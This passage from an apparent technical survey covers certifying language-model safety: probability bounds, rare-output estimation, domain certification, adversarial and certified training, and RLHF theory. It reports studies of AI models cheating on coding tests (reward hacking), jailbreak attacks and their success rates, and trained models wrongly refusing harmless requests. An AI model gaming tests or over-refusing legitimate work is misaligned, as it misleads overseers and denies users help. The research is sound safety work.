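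The comparison did not include Clopper-Pearson intervals, so the factor of 7.6 measures BEAVER's advantage over another deterministic method. Clopper-Pearson intervals would probably have done much better than the baseline. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to sample 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 16 of them violated the oracle, a 99 percent interval would put p above 10 percent. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B assigned toxic answers an average probability of at least 68 percent. A tester who accepts a 1 percent risk of error could therefore reach many of the same verdicts by counting violations in sampled answers.

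### Long answers, decoding and oracles

Answer length limits BEAVER more than model size does. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a partial answer falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 31 tokens, and BEAVER stops exploring it. Ordinary chat answers run to hundreds of tokens, so nearly all of their probability would remain unresolved. A smaller tolerance helps but requires much more computation. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126.

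The certificates apply to sampling at temperature 1 from the model's full distribution. If the model always takes the most probable token, each prompt has only one answer, so no prompt is left undecided. In a test with that setting, the number of risky prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 103 to 85 on code and from 52 to 31 on toxicity.

Rounding also affects BEAVER's verdicts. Two identical runs gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Each run's limits are exact for the probabilities that run received.

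BEAVER accepts any deterministic oracle, but no complete specification of harm exists for an oracle to implement. The privacy oracle counts any address on its list, whether or not it belongs to the person in the prompt. The toxicity oracle has the same errors as its classifier. In an earlier test on 318 prompts, moving the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 changed the number of risky prompts by up to 42, depending on the model.

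### Do answers follow the written reasoning?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people sometimes judge a model's safety by reading it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether safe reasoning leads to safe answers. For each task, they used 10 prompts and sampled 50 pieces of reasoning per prompt from two models. They then used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each piece.

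On toxicity, when a model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was risky in only 6 of 103 cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only 45 of the 103 cases and 1 of the 301, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways and each phrasing has too little probability.

The results look worse on code. When the oracle accepted the code drafted in the reasoning, the answer was still risky in 11 of 49 cases for the first model and 80 of 164 for the second. But in the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. These cases show that reading the reasoning can miss a risk, but they don't show that the model completed a safe draft and then wrote something else in the answer.

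### Searching only for failures

Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree but search it for harmful answers. They average the network's internal vectors over examples of harmful answers and over examples of harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. Their method expands partial answers that are probable and close to this direction, then adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total is a sound lower limit on p even if the direction predicts harm poorly, because missing harmful answers can only make the total smaller.

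The tree search can reveal failures that sampling would almost never find. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for p, the probability of a harmful answer. The tree search gave a proven lower limit of 0.0000004. For Phi-4, the lower limit on another prompt was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A limit this small adds little about practical risk, because every answer has some probability above zero in a model that samples from its whole vocabulary. The oracle in these tests was a short list of words, and it would also reject an answer that mentioned one of them for a good reason.

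A lower limit on p can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the rest of the tree might contain many failures or none. BEAVER gives both limits by tracking everything it has not explored. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER. It certified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47.

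### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A deterministic result applies to only one prompt, but a tester can combine such results with random sampling to estimate how many prompts in a larger set are risky. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task at random from a larger set. The toxicity set, for example, paired each of 50 sentence beginnings with 100 sets of provocative instructions. From the number of risky prompts in each sample, they calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the proportion in the larger set. With 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of the toxicity prompts were risky for Gemma-3-12B and at least 13.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. For every model, at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts were risky.

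The lower limits are valid for the true share of risky prompts, but the upper limits are not, because some of the open prompts may also be risky. For Qwen3-4B, 104 of the 300 toxicity prompts stayed open, nearly twice as many as BEAVER certified as risky. The certificate covers only prompts drawn from the stated set.

A simpler method is to sample one answer per prompt and count the failures, as in the earlier example of 299 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, who used sampling to certify how well models comprehend knowledge and how often they show bias. *Lumos* (2025) describes such a test for medicine. A program picks a random drug from a medical database, along with one disease the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. The model must choose the drug from four options. The database supplies the correct answer, so this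 certificate has an unusually reliable oracle, and answer length is not an obstacle.

Most properties have to be checked by a less reliable judge. Suppose a judge flags 80 percent of bad answers but also 5 percent of good ones. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) of all answers, so a flagged share of 8 percent corresponds to a true rate of only 4 percent. The judge's error rates are also estimates, usually from answers that people have labeled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives statistical certificates for imperfect judges and warns that they hold only relative to such labeled data, so any bias in the labels carries over to the certificates.

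Every certificate of this kind depends on how the tester collected the answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states the conditions for one such guarantee. The prompts may include jailbreaks, but their distribution, the model, the sampling settings and the system prompt must all stay the same after certification. If any of these changes, the tester has to recompute the certificate on newly labeled answers.

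### Estimating very rare outputs

A widely used model answers far more prompts than anyone can test, so developers may care about failures too rare to appear in any practical sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always chose the most probable token, so the only randomness was in the prompt. For eight simple prompt distributions, they estimated how often a model would output a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true frequencies, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

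Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, Q, under which the rare token is more common, and weights each prompt that triggers the token by D(x)/Q(x), where D is the original distribution. For example, if every triggering prompt is 1,000 times as likely under Q, a one-in-a-million event turns up about 65 times in 65,536 runs. Each occurrence counts as one thousandth, so the estimate is still about one in a million. The method uses gradients to find a good Q, much as an attacker uses them to search for a jailbreak. If it finds no prompt that triggers the token, its estimate is zero.

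The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such a prompt. One version records the network's last internal vector for each sampled prompt and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the resulting vectors would produce the token. In this way, 65,536 real vectors yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

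Both approaches beat ordinary sampling in the tests, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still think the other approach is worth pursuing. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but one could easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

None of these estimates is a bound. Because many of them were exactly zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that can handle estimates of zero, and an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a probability of 0.1 given the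 one before, the event has a probability of one in a million.

Their estimator was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer overestimates, but a method that usually overestimates can still sometimes guess too low.

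All these tests concern a single output token, which a simple filter could block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long answers or actions in the world. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, addresses the scale of deployment instead. It takes each test prompt's probability of producing an unwanted output and uses the highest of these to forecast how the risk grows as users send more prompts. The forecast assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that the pattern among the highest probabilities continues. The paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work, so its forecasts are not statistical certificates.

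### A bound that holds for every prompt

Attackers choose their prompts, so a guarantee that holds for every prompt would be worth much more than one that holds only over a distribution of prompts. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for systems that should stay on one topic, such as a medical chatbot. Its method, VALID, adds a small guide model, G, trained only on text about the permitted topic. G does not take the user's prompt as input, so the prompt cannot affect G(y), the probability that G assigns to an answer y.

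The main model, L, proposes an answer of N tokens. VALID accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k is a number that the developer chooses. In other words, the main model may favour the answer over the guide by a factor of at most 2ᵏ per token, on average. If VALID rejects the answer, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. If an answer y fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it. If y passes, the chance that the main model proposes it on any one attempt is L(y | x), which the test has shown to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With at most T attempts, the probability that the system returns y is therefore

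M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that don't exist yet. If a jailbreak makes an off-topic answer very likely under L, VALID becomes more likely to reject that answer.

For example, let k = 2 and T = 1, and take an off-topic answer of 20 tokens to which the guide gives a probability of 0.01 per token. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻²⁸. For an on-topic answer of the same length with a probability of 0.3 per token, the bound is about 38. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound doesn't restrict that answer, as intended.

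In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. When Emde and colleagues set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic answers, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for at least 95 percent of the off-topic answers in their test set. They also chose k to keep the bound below a fixed limit for every off-topic test answer. A limit of 10⁻⁵ lowered the score on a medical benchmark from 73.4 to 66.7 percent, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered it to 47.7 percent.

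The bound applies to each answer separately, and there are enormously many possible off-topic answers. Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year in total. They suggest limiting the probability of each forbidden answer to about 10⁻⁹. Any single forbidden answer would then appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, but a thousand of them, each at the limit, could appear a total of about 315 times a year.

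Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers would limit their total probability, but nobody can list all those answers. For 20-token answers with k = 2, the total bound would be useful only if the guide gave all off-topic answers together a probability well below 10⁻¹². The fixed limits in the medical test therefore cover a finite list of off-topic answers and are only an estimate for the rest. Length has a different effect here than in BEAVER. For off-topic text, the bound on each answer usually shrinks as the answer gets longer, but the number of possible answers grows.

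The guide replaces an oracle, and it measures whether an answer is on topic rather than whether it is harmful. It may fail to distinguish a correct medical answer from a similar sentence that means the opposite. Because the prompt isn't part of its input, it can also accept an answer that fits the topic by accident. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer when a user asks a tax chatbot how often to file a return, but VALID might accept the same answer when a user asks how often to shower.

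## Does training for robustness produce robust language models?

The certificates described so far apply to a model that has already been trained. Developers can also change the training, either to make attacks succeed less often or to make the model easier to verify. Training against attacks has made language models much harder to break in tests, but it gives no guarantee. Training for verifiability has produced guarantees for image classifiers, though it makes them considerably less accurate, and it has so far produced very little for models that write text.

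### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs that an attack has altered. It is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, N(x) is the perturbation set around a training input x, and L is the loss, which is high when the network's output is far from the correct answer y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. With images, an attack usually changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, while staying within N(x). The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

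The toy classifier with scores 3x₁ and 2x₂ shows one round of this. If each number can change by up to 0.21 around (1, 1), the worst input is (0.79, 1.21), where class A trails by 0.05. A training step of size 0.1 on that input raises the first weight by 0.1 × 0.79, to 3.079, and lowers the second by 0.1 × 1.21, to 1.879. Class A's smallest lead over the same range of inputs is now 0.16, and the safe radius has grown from 0.2 to 0.24.

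The worst input was easy to find because the scores are linear. In a deep network, the attack may miss it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack finds an input with a loss of 0.5 and another input in the same set has a loss of 3, the training may leave the higher loss unchanged. Researchers can only measure robustness with the attacks they know, and many defences of this kind have proved weaker against stronger or better-tuned attacks.

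### Three places to perturb a language model

A chat model has no single correct answer to train towards, so developers use a three-part loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers to an attacked prompt, raises the probability of safe ones and preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The attack is also harder to run, because text can't change in small steps along a gradient.

The most direct solution is to search for real attack text during training. R2D2 (2024) does this with GCG suffixes and takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) needs less compute because it shifts the prompt's embeddings within a small ball, but most of the shifted vectors don't correspond to any text.

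Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the network's internal activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. The hope is that a disturbance inside the network can set off a failure even if nobody knows which prompt would cause it. If f is the part of the network before the perturbed layer and g the part after it, a targeted version solves

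min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ],

where y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The perturbation δ makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the training reverses this. One implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), perturbs four places in the network, takes 16 gradient steps to find each δ and trains for 500 steps.

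*MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) compares these methods with its own, which shifts the embeddings of paraphrased harmful requests. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The test used 40 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

| Training | Estimated cost | GCG succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
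|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | $20 | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| LAT | $8 | 45% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| MixAT | $11 | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every attack of the kind used in its training, but paraphrased requests still succeeded 65 percent of the time. A second variant of LAT reduced the "any attack" figure to 52.5 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 56 to 23 percent, which is no better than guessing. Dékány and colleagues found LAT hard to tune and couldn't reproduce the better results of a model that LAT's developers had released, so LAT may perform better than the table shows.

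MixAT's gains extended to attacks it had not trained on. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, three other automated rephrasing or search attacks succeeded on 70 to 97.5 percent of requests before training and on at most 7.5 percent afterwards. The training cost about $53 and barely changed the MMLU score. But the model answered only 47.2 percent of harmless requests after training, down from 98.8 percent, so some of the robustness probably comes from refusing more requests of all kinds.

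### New attacks and new tests

Robustness carries over better to new attacks that resemble those used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on a few kinds of altered message and compared it with a filter trained on all of them. On unseen alterations of the same general type, the first filter was at most 2.3 percentage points worse. When spammers replaced letters with look-alike characters, it was 19.8 points worse.

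How robust a chat model's defence appears can depend heavily on the test. Dékány and colleagues tested a released LAT version of Llama-3-8B and found that at least one attack succeeded on 40 percent of requests. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) found a figure of 96 percent for what appears to be the same released model. They used different requests and included an attack, absent from the earlier study, that succeeded on 92 percent of requests by itself.

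Akhondzadeh and colleagues also studied what a model does after it starts to comply with a harmful request. Most adversarial training rewards fixed refusals, which mainly affects how an answer starts. One such method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a more varied set of harmful requests. After DAT, a version of Qwen2.5-14B gave the same refusal in 99.7 percent of 100,000 answers to harmful requests. When the first eight tokens of its answer were already compliant, it no longer refused directly but usually broke off or produced meaningless text, and sometimes complied.

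In their alternative, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), the model answers an attacked prompt while a frozen copy receives the original request without the attack. At each token of the harmful answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's, so the model can learn to stop partway through. The table shows the results on 100 harmful requests, with XSTest again measuring how many harmless requests the model answers.

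| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no added training | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added training | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |

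ASD also makes models respond worse to harmless requests. For example, when asked how to terminate a Python process, the ASD version of Qwen produced an objection before giving the commands. ASD includes training on ordinary prompts to limit this problem. Without that training, a version of Llama trained for a single round answered none of the harmless requests.

ASD has a theorem that bounds the difference between the attacked model's refusal rate and the copy's, but the theorem does not certify that the trained model is robust. At any point in an answer, let K be the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over continuations. Their probabilities of eventually refusing then differ by at most √(K/2). If K were 0.02 and the copy refused 95 percent of the time, the attacked model would refuse at least 85 percent of the time. However, training only reduces an approximation of K on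 sampled answers, and the copy's own refusal rate is also uncertain. Akhondzadeh and colleagues stress that when an attack never succeeded in their tests, a longer search or different random choices might still have succeeded.

### Does a larger model help?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

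Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness but used more computation, since processing each one takes more. They also better resisted attack text inserted slightly earlier in the prompt than it had been in training. When the attack text came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness.

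Attackers can also use more computation. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, if the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. That suggestion extrapolates from classifiers and assumes that developers keep increasing both model size and training.

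More recent tests of chat models also show no simple trend. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that size does not predict robustness among seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. All three resisted most attacks, but sustained automated attacks could break them, and newer versions were not always more robust.

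### Training for a provable bound

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a verifier. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, often computed with interval bounds, so a low value guarantees a low loss on every input in the perturbation set. However, a loose bound penalises networks that are already safe.

The small network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) shows why training on interval bounds can reduce accuracy. For x between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds 1, but its interval upper bound is 2. Suppose training has to bring that bound below 1.5 and can change only the multipliers a and b in y = a·ReLU(x + 1) − b·ReLU(x), which both start at 1. The upper bound is 2a, so a must fall below 0.75. The output at x = 0 equals a, so it also falls from 1 to less than 0.75. If 1 was the correct value there, training has made the network less accurate even though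 its output was already below 1.5 over the whole range.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained this way are less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which get well over 90 percent of unaltered images right. Ladner and colleagues report results for recent networks. When every colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255, one network classifies 57.19 percent of unaltered test images correctly and is both correct and provably robust on 35.49 percent. With changes of up to 2 steps, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design are 83.54 and 66.04 percent.

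Better verification of the finished network would hardly raise the 35.49 percent, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 percent of the images. On about a fifth of the test images, the network is correct but a permitted change alters its answer.

No comparable result appears to exist for a language model that generates text. The closest cases are the small text classifiers trained with interval bounds to withstand word substitutions. One of the small vision transformers in VNN-COMP was also trained with an interval-bound term, but with a weight of only 0.01. For a large transformer, interval bounds would be so loose at the start of training that they would give almost no indication of which weights to change.

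### Limiting how fast outputs can change

Another way to make a network certifiable is to limit how strongly it reacts to any change in its input. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. If a classifier's top score leads the next by m, its answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of m / (√2 K) from the input. The toy classifier has K = 3 and a lead of 1 at (1, 1), which gives a certified radius of 0.236, slightly less than the exact radius of 0.277. Once K is known, a certificate requires only one run of the network.

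For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid K, but it grows quickly. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. They left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

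In fact, standard dot-product attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Take three tokens, each represented by a single number: 0, s and −s. If queries, keys and values all equal these numbers, the first token's scores are all 0, so it gives each token a weight of one third. Moving the first token slightly above 0 shifts its attention towards s and away from −s. Its output changes at a rate of

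(variance of the three numbers) + 1/3 = (2s² + 1)/3.

This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It exceeds any K when s is large enough.

Limiting the size of the vectors makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but the known bounds grow with that size and with the number of tokens, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). Kim and colleagues instead changed the formula to L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key and uses the same matrix to produce both. In the example with s = 10, the two distant tokens get almost no weight, so they can no longer cause large changes in the output. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens.

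### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept dot-product attention but divided its scores by d instead of √d, and limited the size of the vectors that enter it. They removed layer normalisation and capped the weight matrices after every training step. Ordinary transformers add each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz bound at every layer even if the block's own constant is 1. Newhouse and colleagues avoided this by taking a weighted average of the two instead.

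With 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, their model predicted Shakespeare's text with 60 percent accuracy. The results were much weaker for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Tightest constraint | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser constraint | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest constraint, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

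A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but too large to be useful as a certificate. Even if the top token led by 10 points, the guarantee would cover only embedding changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant is probably far lower. On a large batch of text, no internal value in this model exceeded 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model operates far from the worst case. However, a certificate has to use the proven bound, because these values were measured on only one batch.

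Even the bound of 10 would guarantee little when words are changed. The training caps each token's vector at a norm of 1, so replacing one word can move its vector by up to 2. The bound then allows the model's outputs to move by up to 20, measured the same way.

Existing models are also hard to certify. *BlockCert* (2025) notes that nobody can currently prove a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every block of a real transformer over all its inputs. It assumes this property in its main theorem and certifies local bounds only for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model.

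### Which gains are guaranteed?

All the improvements in jailbreak resistance described here were measured by running attacks, so they hold only for those attacks and the amount of search each was allowed. The certified accuracies of image classifiers are guaranteed, but only for small pixel changes around particular images. The Lipschitz bounds enforced on language models are also guaranteed, but at 145 million parameters no model has combined a useful bound with competitive accuracy.

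## What does training with human feedback change?

Adversarial training and certified training both start from a loss that the developer wrote. RLHF takes its target from a reward model, which serves as the specification. A proof about the reward applies to what people want only where the reward model represents it accurately.

Suppose a reward model measures quality correctly except that it adds 0.01 for every word. A correct answer of 50 words with a true quality of 2 scores 2.5. A wrong answer of 300 words with a true quality of 0 scores 3. A verifier could therefore prove that a policy's answers always score at least 2.9 even if the policy writes only 300-word wrong answers like this one. To conclude anything about quality, the verifier would also have to prove that the reward model's error on the policy's answers is at most some limit e. Quality would then be at least 2.9 − e. The error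 here is 3, so the proof guarantees only that quality is at least −0.1.

### Reward hacking

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem systematically in 2022. Nobody can compute the true score of an answer, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained the policy against the proxy. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold score eventually fell.

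Ono and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a newer training method. They tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how often the gold model preferred its summary to one written by a person. The rate was 15.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, peaked at 55.8 percent during reinforcement learning, and fell to 21.0 percent by the end of training. The proxy's accuracy in ranking pairs of the policy's answers had dropped towards 50 percent, the level of random guessing. Larger models did better on this task. The rate for Qwen2.5 3B rose from 35.6 to 89.9 percent.

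In coding tasks the reward often comes from automatic tests instead of human preferences, and a model can pass the tests without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of coding problems that have no honest solution, and on 20.0 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

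Reward hacking learned on tasks where it does little harm can carry over to tasks where it does serious harm. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning a model on low-harm reward hacks raised its rate of successful hacks on serious-harm tasks from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made transfer easier.

### The best policy for a given reward

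RLHF makes bad answers rarer without ruling them out, and a formula for the best policy gives their exact probability. Written out for one prompt x, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = the sum over y of π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where π₀ is the reference model. To find the policy that maximises J, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When this replaces r in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

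J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. In the earlier example with two answers, the formula weights the good one by e² and the bad one by 1, which again gives 88 percent.

Because an exponential is never zero, the best policy gives some probability to every answer that has a finite reward and a nonzero probability under the reference model. With β = 1, an answer with reference probability 0.001 and a reward 5 below that of all the others still has a probability of about 0.001 × e⁻⁵, or 6.7 in a million. Reducing that probability below one in a billion would take a reward gap of about 13.8.

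Halving β to 0.5 lowers the probability to 45 in a billion, but it also increases the effect of errors in the reward. If the reward model wrongly scored the same answer 5 above the others, the best policy would give that answer a probability of 13 percent at β = 1 and 96 percent at β = 0.5.

The formula describes the target of training, but a real run stops before reaching it and updates the policy on a limited set of prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies how much any alignment method could achieve with a fixed reward and base model, and its limits also rely on an ideal reward model.

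### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

Suppose that under the reference model the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average reward is then 2. A new policy could give answers that score above 1,000 one percent of the time, instead of one time in a million, and otherwise behave as before. Those answers average 2,000, so the average reward rises to about 22, at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference model. If the policy instead gives answers that score above a million one time in 100,000, the average reward is again about 22, but the divergence is only 0.00015.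 Using still higher thresholds can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero with the same average reward, and the same method works for any target average reward.

If the reward distribution has a light tail, the average reward can't rise much without a large KL divergence. For example, if the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 20 takes a KL divergence of at least 17.

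Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true utility of an answer plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, the extreme rewards come from the error. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Z(x) in the formula for the best policy becomes infinite, so no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

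They then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, which means light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it one percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Because the gain is so small for such a large divergence, these reward models do not seem vulnerable to this failure.

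The theorem shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward rules them out. Strictly speaking, a model with a maximum answer length has finitely many answers, so its rewards are always bounded, but they can still be heavy-tailed over the range that matters. The favourable result assumes that error and utility are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

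### Prompts that bring back rare behaviour

If RLHF leaves a bad answer with a probability of a few in a million, an attacker may be able to find a prompt that makes it likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They score every sentence from −1 to 1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model's distribution over text into a badly behaved and a well-behaved part:

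P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊, with w above zero.

The theorem assumes that the bad part stays bad, with an average score of at most some negative number γ after any prompt. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable. However many sentences one has already drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence must average more than a fixed number D. Then for every ε above zero there is a prompt of

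(1/D) · ( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

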